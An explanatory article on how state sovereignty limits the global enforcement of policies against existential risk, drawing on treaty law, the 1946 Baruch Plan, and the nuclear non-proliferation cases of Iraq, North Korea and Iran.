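# State sovereignty and the global enforcement of policies against existential risk

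## Sovereignty, enforcement and why some remedies need every state

State sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its own territory and its freedom from outside authority. It makes existential risk harder to reduce when a remedy works only if nearly every government applies it, because no higher body can reliably make them do so. Inspections of nuclear plants, rules on dangerous biological research and limits on the most capable AI systems all face this problem in some form. Diplomats have argued over it since 1946, when the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority.

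*Existential Risk* (2017), a report by the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A disaster whose survivors could never rebuild a society would therefore count. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, which may fall short of that. The report cites one model in which a war with 4,000 nuclear weapons cools the planet by about 8°C and stops food from growing for four to five years. Other models suggest that a regional war with 100 weapons could put two billion people at risk of starvation, which would be a global catastrophe but probably not the end of humanity. Much of the historical evidence on how states behave under common rules comes from these lesser dangers, so it applies to extinction only by analogy. A government might behave better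 with everyone's survival at stake, or it might not believe the warning.

Countries also have an economic reason to do too little about existential risk. A country that reduces such a risk pays the whole cost but receives a small share of the benefit, most of which goes to other countries and to people not yet born. Each government therefore has a reason to free ride, benefiting from other countries' restraint without sharing its cost. Within a country, the government can tax people to pay for clean air or defence, but the Global Priorities Project points out that nothing comparable exists between countries.

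### What a sovereign state has

Sovereignty involves both authority and power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry distinguishes authority, a right to command, from the mere power to make others obey. A sovereign is superior to every other authority in its territory and free from outside interference. This freedom from interference causes most of the trouble for global rules.

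The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separated four meanings of the word:

- Domestic sovereignty is the authority of a government inside its borders and its ability to regulate what happens there.
- Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, including money, people and viruses.
- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which lets a government make treaties.
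- Vattelian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from the territory. The name comes from Emmerich de Vattel, the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist who helped to formulate the principle. Many writers call it Westphalian, after the peace of 1648.

A state can have some kinds of sovereignty without the others. The communist states of eastern Europe had full legal recognition during the Cold War while the Soviet Union interfered heavily in their governments. The members of the European Union used their legal sovereignty to sign away some of their Vattelian sovereignty.

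A state can also have a legal right to territory it doesn't control, or control territory without a recognized right to it. Russia has controlled Crimea *de facto* without general recognition of its *de jure* right to the territory. For enforcement, the gap between legal right and actual control matters most inside a country. One government may sign a research ban in good faith but be unable to make its own laboratories obey, while another may have full control of its laboratories but refuse to allow outside inspections. Outsiders see the research continue in both cases. Money and training might help the weak government, but they would do nothing about the unwilling one.

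Krasner calls the system of sovereign states "organized hypocrisy" because states profess non-intervention but have violated it in every period. Rulers sometimes give up part of their autonomy by agreement. Stronger states also take it from weaker ones through threats or imposition. But these methods depend on the target being weaker, so they work poorly against a great power.

### Consent, withdrawal and the veto

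International law starts from consent. Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which governs other treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to them, however many other governments sign. A state that has agreed must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. The signatories cannot lawfully force a holdout to join, since the Convention treats as void any treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter.

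States can usually withdraw their consent to a treaty. According to *Terminating Treaties*, by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2012), most treaties contain an exit clause. Using one can be very simple. On 20 November 2026, Tajikistan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. The exit clause requires written notification and a year's wait, according to the United Nations' notice on the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2026).

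The rules are less clear for treaties without an exit clause. The Vienna Convention allows withdrawal from them only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on twelve months' notice. Helfer recounts that Humphrey Waldock, who worked on the draft for the UN's International Law Commission, listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely if they had no exit clause. The drafters disagreed over his list and compromised on the vaguer wording. When North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause, the UN Human Rights Committee and the Secretary-General both rejected the attempt. Their rejection settled North Korea's legal position but could not control its conduct.

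Averell Schmidt, using a data set of the treaties registered with the United Nations, found that withdrawing from a treaty damages a state's relations with the other members, which afterwards ratify fewer agreements with it. This damage is slow to take effect, and a government that fears for its security may well accept it.

The Security Council is the exception to the need for state consent. The United Nations Charter rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members and bars the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but this bar does not apply to enforcement measures under Chapter VII. That chapter lets the Council determine that something threatens the peace and then order economic sanctions, cut communications or use armed force. Even this power rests on consent, because members have promised in advance to carry out the Council's decisions.

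A Chapter VII decision needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and the concurrence of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each of the five therefore has a veto. When the Council deals with the peaceful settlement of a dispute under Chapter VI, a party to the dispute must abstain. The Charter has no such requirement for Chapter VII, so a permanent member can block sanctions against itself or a state it wants to protect. If a danger originates with one of the five, the Council can use the strongest instrument in international law against that state only with its consent.

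### Verification, compliance and enforcement

Verification means finding out whether a state is keeping an agreement, and compliance means that the state is keeping it. Enforcement means penalising a state that breaks a rule, or compelling it to keep the rule. Proposals often offer one of these three things and assume the other two.

The treaty that bans antipersonnel mines has 162 parties, including Ukraine. The Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the campaign for the ban, reported in 2026 that Ukraine had newly used and produced such mines "in violation of its obligations", according to Yeni Şafak's *Landmines, war remnants kill or injure nearly 7,000 in 2025* (2026). This is verification, though by campaigners rather than inspectors with a right of entry, and it found a failure of compliance. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during the Russian invasion, according to the AFP account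 published as Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Enforcement would require a further step, perhaps a sanction, which the Monitor has no power to impose.

A treaty can also fall short without any breach, because states can leave it or never join. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the mine ban in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia. They were the first states to leave it. Russia, China, India and the United States never joined, and Russia has used mines intensively in Ukraine, according to the Monitor. Flawless verification and stern penalties for parties would not have bound the states that stayed out.

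Treaty law itself offers only a weak remedy. After a material breach, the Vienna Convention entitles the other parties, under various conditions, to suspend or end the treaty. This is a sensible punishment for breaking a trade agreement, since the offender loses the benefits, but ending a ban on a weapon that could kill everyone would allow the other states to build it too.

### The argument that refusal had been neglected

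*What if states don't listen?* appeared in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good. Its writer had a background in international relations, law and activism against authoritarian governments. The essay divides a policy against existential risk into four phases: working out which problems exist and matter most, devising solutions, pushing for national and global laws that adopt them, and pushing governments to carry out those laws. By the writer's rough estimate, about 90 per cent of the movement's effort went into technical problem-solving.

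The essay then gives four reasons why a state might fail to act, and sets beside each what the movement was doing about it:

| Why the state does not act | The movement's response |
|---|---|
| Ignorance: it does not know the problem or the solution | Research and publicity |
| Incapacity: it lacks the money or the expertise | Funding and technical help |
| Weak incentives: acting costs too much or is unpopular at home | Lobbying and persuasion |
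| Refusal: it does not want to, full stop | A question mark |

The essay argues that if some governments will refuse to cooperate no matter what others explain, fund or offer, then many strategies against existential risk are "completely unworkable without some restriction of state sovereignty". It then discusses proposals for such restrictions, including UN investigation teams, and replies to objections.

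The claim of neglect rests on the author's reading of the movement and conversations with its members, without any count of grants or publications. The author also concedes exceptions, such as a plan from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, for UN teams to investigate the origins of dangerous biological events. The claim is plausible as a description of one movement in 2022, but harder to accept when the author extends it to specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The essay says very few of these specialists work explicitly on ways to restrict sovereignty, yet arms control negotiators have long fought over inspection.

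The line between weak incentives and refusal is also less firm than the table suggests. One of the essay's examples is Pakistan, whose future prime minister Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto declared in 1965 that if India built a nuclear bomb, his people would "eat grass or leaves, even go hungry" to get one of their own. Even a refusal this strong had a reason behind it, which India might have removed by acting differently. Many other refusals may also come from fears that nobody has managed to calm, or from states not having been offered enough to agree.

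The essay also misreports Krasner as holding that a state must have all four kinds of sovereignty to be sovereign. He argued that a state can have some without the others. His actual view would better support the essay's case, because if sovereignty has separable parts, a government can admit inspectors to its laboratories and keep nearly all the rest of its sovereignty.

### How many states have to act

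How much one state's refusal matters depends on the kind of problem. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods (benefits that reach everyone, including those who did nothing to provide them) by how states' efforts combine. Some depend on the best single effort. If one capable state deflects an asteroid, the whole world is safe from it, even if no other state helped.

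Protection from an asteroid depends on the largest effort any one state makes. Other remedies depend on the sum of efforts, as with greenhouse gases, where a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. A small emitter's refusal therefore hardly matters, while a large emitter's matters a great deal, though other states can partly make up for it. The hardest case is the weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the state that does least. Smallpox eradication was a problem of this kind because the virus could have returned to every country if it had survived in one.

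A weakest-link problem is hard to solve because every state must comply. Suppose that each of the 193 members of the United Nations keeps a rule with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is 0.99^193, or about 14 per cent. On average, about two states would break the rule, which is enough to defeat the remedy. If only the nine states with nuclear weapons had to keep the rule, the chance that all of them did would be 0.99^9, or about 91 per cent.

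| Probability that each state complies | All 9 comply | All 193 comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 63% | 0.005% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 14% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 82% |

The probability that a state complies also depends on the period considered. If each of nine states has a 0.99 probability of complying in a given year, independently of the other states and of other years, the probability that all nine comply for ten years in a row is only about 40 per cent.

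The independence assumption is unrealistic because states react to the same events and to one another. The five that left the mine ban were all responding to one neighbour. Suppose that in nine years out of ten the world is calm and each state complies with probability 0.999, and that in the tenth a crisis lowers the probability to 0.909. The average is still 0.99, but the chance that all 193 comply in a given year rises from 14 to about 74 per cent. In the crisis year, some 17 or 18 states break the rule together, compared with an average of about two a year under independence.

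If states' compliance is not independent, a 99 per cent chance that each state complies means that the chance of all 193 complying could be anywhere between zero and 99 per cent. For nine states, it must be between 91 and 99 per cent, because the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of their 1 per cent failure rates.

It is also unrealistic to give every state the same 0.99 probability of complying. A small, secure country with no weapons programme is less likely to cheat on an arms treaty than a country that expects a war. If 192 states are certain to comply and the last has a 50% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 50%, and further effort spent on the 192 is wasted.

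## The Baruch Plan of 1946: international control of atomic energy

The first attempt to bring atomic weapons under international control depended mainly on two states. The United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build one. That December, the foreign ministers of both countries and Britain proposed a UN commission on the problem. In January 1946, the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission and asked its twelve members how to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and how to protect compliant states from violators.

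A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants to draft a US plan to put before the Commission. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international body should run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry itself. Historians usually call the paper the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

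### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants had started with a simpler idea, in which every state would promise not to make bombs and an international agency would inspect its atomic plants. They studied it in some detail and unanimously rejected it. Producing fuel for a power station and producing explosive for a bomb involve many of the same steps, so a state could do much of the work for a bomb legally, and until the last steps other countries would have little more than its word to rely on.

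Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they inspected because, as Barnard and colleagues pointed out, nobody can look intelligently for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary form, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of scientists and probably students. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone else, and doubted that good engineers would take a job auditing and looking for bad faith. Each state's suspicion that its rivals were cheating would give it a reason to cheat too.

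The proposed Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own and operate the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made explosive material (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). States could still do research and run power stations, with fuel and licences from the Authority. The scheme was feasible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so an agency that controlled uranium would control everything made from it.

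Ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. Inspectors would not have to work out what a government intended to do with a uranium plant, because any such plant outside the Authority's hands would itself be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants on their own territory. States would therefore give up a great deal of sovereignty over a few mines and plants, and outsiders would have less need to inspect the rest of their industry. The search for uranium would be an exception, since the Authority's geologists would need access to every country that might have some.

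The report covered the detection of violations in much more detail than their punishment. The Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the report's approach to enforcement as transparency and cooperation, without immediate punishment. The consultants also placed too much hope in "denaturing", mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. They admitted that a state could reverse the process with a large effort. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the idea was highly speculative and never worked out in practice.

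### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and revised their work. He kept the Authority but, as Zaidi and Dafoe describe, left more of the mining and refining to private firms, and his main addition was punishment for violations.

Baruch addressed the Commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed five offences for the treaty to punish:

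- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally;
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

The treaty would fix the penalties in advance, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch wanted these rules because a violation would leave little time for debate. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He had already dismissed one likely objection as "mouthings about narrow sovereignty".

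Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Baruch inherited most of this sequence, though critics often blame him for it. The consultants had required that a country such as the United States remain relatively secure if the plan collapsed. They wanted the Authority to begin with the world's uranium and take over explosives late. Acheson's committee had added that the United States need not stop making bombs when the Authority began work.

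### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed Baruch's order by putting disarmament before international control. States would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the ban taking effect. Two UN committees would then organise the exchange of scientific information and make sure states kept the agreement. The committees would work under the Security Council, where the permanent members would keep their veto.

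| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | States |
| First step | Survey and control uranium | Survey and control uranium | Ban and destroy bombs |
| When American bombs go | Late, at a date still to be negotiated | After controls and punishments are working | Within three months |
| Who punishes a violator | Left to other states after a warning | States under the treaty, with no veto | Each state at home; the Security Council, with a veto |

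Gromyko defended his plan by appealing to "the principle of sovereignty", under which nations would punish violators within their own borders, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from July 1946. This would hardly deter a government that had ordered the violation itself. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered with a list of bans that states had broken, including those on poisoned wells and dum-dum bullets. In August, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko called the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated" and said that the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary.

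The Soviet position on inspection softened in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes the cables between Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet case looked weak because the delegation seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved this two days later. But a Soviet veto in the Council could still have blocked action on the inspectors' findings.

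The Commission voted on 30 December 1946, according to a US government chronology archived by ICAAD, a human-rights group. Ten members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, so the plan went no further. Even if no member had held a veto, the Council could not have made the Soviet Union sign the treaty.

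The Security Council asked for a second report in March 1947 and had a third on its agenda in June 1948, but by then the debate was a formality. *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, describes the Baruch Plan as a dead letter by early 1947. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

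### Why the talks failed

The order of the stages gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to refuse. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining leverage was American ignorance of its atomic research and its uranium. Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process midway, having given up very little.

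The Soviet plan had the same fault in reverse, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before it had any good way of knowing whether a secret Soviet programme was continuing. A fairer timetable would have been hard to devise because the two sides had such different things to give up. Once the Soviet Union had revealed the locations of its mines and atomic plants, it could never make them secret again, whereas American engineers would still know how to make bombs after the existing ones were destroyed.

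This also helps to explain the Soviet resistance to inspection. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, partly because outsiders might weaken his regime. Inspectors could also have shown the American air force what to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that American planners in the late 1940s had immense difficulty choosing targets because they knew so little about the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence.

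The Wilson Center account warns against reading the cables and the concession of November 1946 as signs that better terms could have overcome this resistance, since Stalin also wanted to deprive the United States of any political gain from its monopoly, and a reasoned alternative to Baruch's plan served that purpose. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. Memory may be unreliable after so long, but his view is consistent with the fact that Stalin had ordered the crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke.

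American leaders were also reluctant to give up their weapon. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Baruch and his associates expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades, so they preferred no agreement to further concessions. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946. The department's history gives a more defensive motive. American troops were going home while Soviet troops were still in Europe, and the bomb seemed to offset the imbalance.

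The monopoly was also weaker than most of these officials knew. One war plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the United States had about seven. If American leaders had known how few bombs they had and how soon the monopoly would end, they might have bargained harder for an agreement, or they might have gone to war. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible information about Soviet progress could have prompted calls for an attack.

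American support for international control fell sharply after news of a Soviet atomic spy ring broke in February 1946. Disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran had already damaged trust. Historians disagree about how much the spying changed American policy. The news cannot explain Stalin's decision to build a bomb, which he had made months earlier.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal American and Soviet military power, or less rivalry in Europe and Asia. As they acknowledge, their evidence is stronger on American policy than on Soviet policy, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

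The plan's failure is hard to blame on sovereignty alone. Gromyko did appeal to sovereignty, but the Soviet government also had a more specific objection, that its rival would control the new Authority. Skobel'tsyn predicted that any such organisation would "in reality" probably be American, and he had good reason to think so, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN at the time. *Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, nevertheless treats the episode as an example of countries refusing to give up sovereignty even for humanity's good.

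### Would removing the veto have mattered?

Much of the debate in 1946 was about Baruch's attack on the veto, although several people on his own side thought the attack was pointless. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded his speech in public privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse and no country's veto would matter much. Wallace added that the other signatories would then be free to take any action they thought necessary, including declaring war.

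They had a legal basis for this view, because the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence that states can use without the Security Council's permission. The principles for a control treaty listed in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* barred the use of a veto to protect a wilful violator and stated that a grave violation might give rise to this right. States willing to fight could therefore have done so whether or not the veto remained.

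Removing the veto would have made more difference against a small state with a powerful ally than against the Soviet Union, because the ally could no longer have blocked sanctions, and sanctions might have been enough. Sanctions would probably have failed against the Soviet Union, leaving war as the only penalty. At the end of 1947, the United States had 13 atomic bombs and too few troops to defeat the Soviet army, which in a war would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. If the United States had broken the treaty before the plan's last stage, the other members would have had to punish the only country with atomic bombs.

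Removing the veto might still have helped enforcement a little, because some governments that would hesitate to fight on their own judgement might join a war that the UN had ordered, and a larger coalition might deter a violator. But in return for this small gain, Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to make a large concession by giving up its only protection against a Council full of American allies. He had also told the public that the point was essential, which made it hard for him to drop it.

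Some people in the West wanted to enforce atomic control by war. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, had also called for the United States to threaten war. Truman's government never tried this, and abolishing the veto would not have removed the obstacles. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the public was tired of war, the United States had few bombs, and its planners did not know where to aim them.

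## Nuclear non-proliferation: Iraq, North Korea and Iran

After the 1946 plan for international control failed, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested atomic bombs by 1964. Governments then settled for the narrower aim of stopping the weapons from spreading further. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets states keep their own nuclear plants while an international agency inspects them. This is close to the arrangement that the American consultants had rejected as too weak in 1946.

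### The treaty's bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967. The five permanent members of the Security Council meet this definition. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. In return, it keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

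The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they did not violate the treaty when they built nuclear weapons.

The right to peaceful energy complicates non-proliferation because the NPT does not forbid enrichment, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. A party can therefore lawfully come close to building a bomb and then leave the treaty. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* explains that Article X allows a state to withdraw if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests. It must notify the other parties and the Security Council three months in advance, which gives the Council time to react but no new power to stop the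 withdrawal.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. These checks are called safeguards. They work in five steps:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and facilities, and hands over the design of each plant.
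2. It keeps accounts of the material, much as a bank does of money, and reports what comes in, goes out and changes form.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material itself. They weigh and sample it, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.
4. If the figures do not match or the state obstructs the inspectors, the agency's director general tells its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find the state in non-compliance by a majority vote, and nobody has a veto.
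5. The Board reports the finding to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or force if no permanent member objects.

Safeguards of this kind are much better for detecting the loss of declared material than for finding a plant that the state never declared. After inspectors discovered an undeclared programme in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The state must let inspectors into more places, sometimes at a few hours' notice, where they can swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work.

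The NPT obliges a state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but the Additional Protocol is a separate agreement, so it is voluntary. Under the consent rule, the IAEA Board's approval of the text in 1997 did not impose the extra duties on states that had already joined the treaty. More than 140 states have since brought a protocol into force. Brazil has refused, partly because it objects to accepting more inspection while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals.

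### Iraq: a hidden programme and a mistaken war

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found all the declared reactor fuel in place, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there.

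After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it also began a crash effort to make a single bomb out of the safeguarded fuel. A US-led coalition authorised by the Security Council drove Iraq out of Kuwait early in 1991, before the effort had produced anything. In April the Council made a lasting ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and Iraq accepted because it had lost the war.

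Inspectors from the IAEA and a special UN commission now had the right to go anywhere in Iraq, take documents and destroy what they found. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from lorries carrying enrichment equipment. In September the authorities held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back papers about the bomb programme. Even so, the inspectors uncovered most of the nuclear programme within about a year and demolished its main surviving buildings.

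After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found far more of Iraq's nuclear program than the coalition's air forces had. They eventually identified more than twenty nuclear sites, but only two had been on the target list when the bombing began, according to a study that the US Air Force commissioned.

The Council kept up sanctions on almost all Iraqi trade to make the government cooperate, which caused ordinary Iraqis great hardship. Cooperation broke down in 1998 and the inspectors left that December, shortly before American and British air strikes. They did not return until November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme after three months of inspections. He added that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

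The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March, without a new resolution from the Council. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq had destroyed much of the stockpile secretly and kept poor records, so it could not prove what it had done. Saddam Hussein had also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have such weapons.

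The 2003 inspectors were right about Iraq's nuclear programme, but they could not control how governments used their findings. Sovereignty did little to protect Iraq, which was weak and had no ally willing to fight for it. The greater problem was that the states able to enforce the rules had already made up their minds about the facts.

### North Korea: withdrawal and a bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not conclude a safeguards agreement until 1992. Within months, the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium, the other main bomb material, more often than it had declared. The agency asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country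 to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

In 1994 the United States considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor, which produced North Korea's plutonium. American officials feared that this would start a war in Korea with enormous casualties, since Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery. They negotiated instead, and in October North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

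The freeze lasted eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would withdraw from the treaty the next day, claiming it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Board referred the case to the Security Council again in February, but China opposed sanctions and the Council took no significant action for more than three years.

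North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, despite long-standing American sanctions. Five days later the UN Security Council imposed its own sanctions under Chapter VII. It tightened them after several of North Korea's five later tests, the last of which was in 2017. The UN sanctions came too late to prevent the bomb. They also relied on China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade and has feared its collapse more than its weapons. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored violations.

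The European Union still insists, in the *EU Statement* from its diplomatic service, the EEAS, that North Korea "cannot and will never have the status of a nuclear weapon State" under the NPT. This position matters in law, but it does not bring inspectors back to Yongbyon.

### Iran: from the 2015 deal to the strikes

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council then ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions. Iran kept enriching, but harsher American and European sanctions on oil and banking sharply reduced its income and helped bring about a deal in July 2015. In return for sanctions relief, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, give up most of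 its stockpile and apply the Additional Protocol provisionally.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure, known as the snapback, to stop a permanent member of the UN Security Council from using its veto to shield Iran from sanctions. If a member of the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision and so bring the sanctions back.

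No such mechanism restrained the United States, which left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the deal's limits. Iran began exceeding those limits in stages from 2019. Iran's UN ambassador attributes the crisis to the American withdrawal, European failures to keep the deal and the later attacks, according to Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown*.

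In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never brought into force. It also stopped following a rule that requires states to give the IAEA the design of a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency regards this rule as legally binding on Iran. Iran was the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that was not following the rule.

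The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, but enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach that level. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's stock contained up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for ten.

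On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, as Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month.

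### The return of UN sanctions and the loss of inspection

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025. Russia and China proposed delaying it by about six months, but only four of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour and nine voted against, according to Middle East Eye. The sanctions returned at the end of September and, as the snapback's designers had intended, no country friendly to Iran could block them.

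Russia and China then refused to recognise the result. According to a United Nations transcript, they argue that the committee overseeing the old sanctions ceased to exist in 2015 and that the resolution behind the deal expired in October 2025. The National (2026) reported that the committee still had no chair or panel of experts a year later. Britain maintained that every UN member must apply the sanctions, but Russia's ambassador said Moscow would not allow them "under any circumstances". The snapback could restore the legal duty to apply sanctions without a vote, but it could not force great powers to comply.

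On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for bringing inspectors back. Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board of Governors passed another resolution against Iran.

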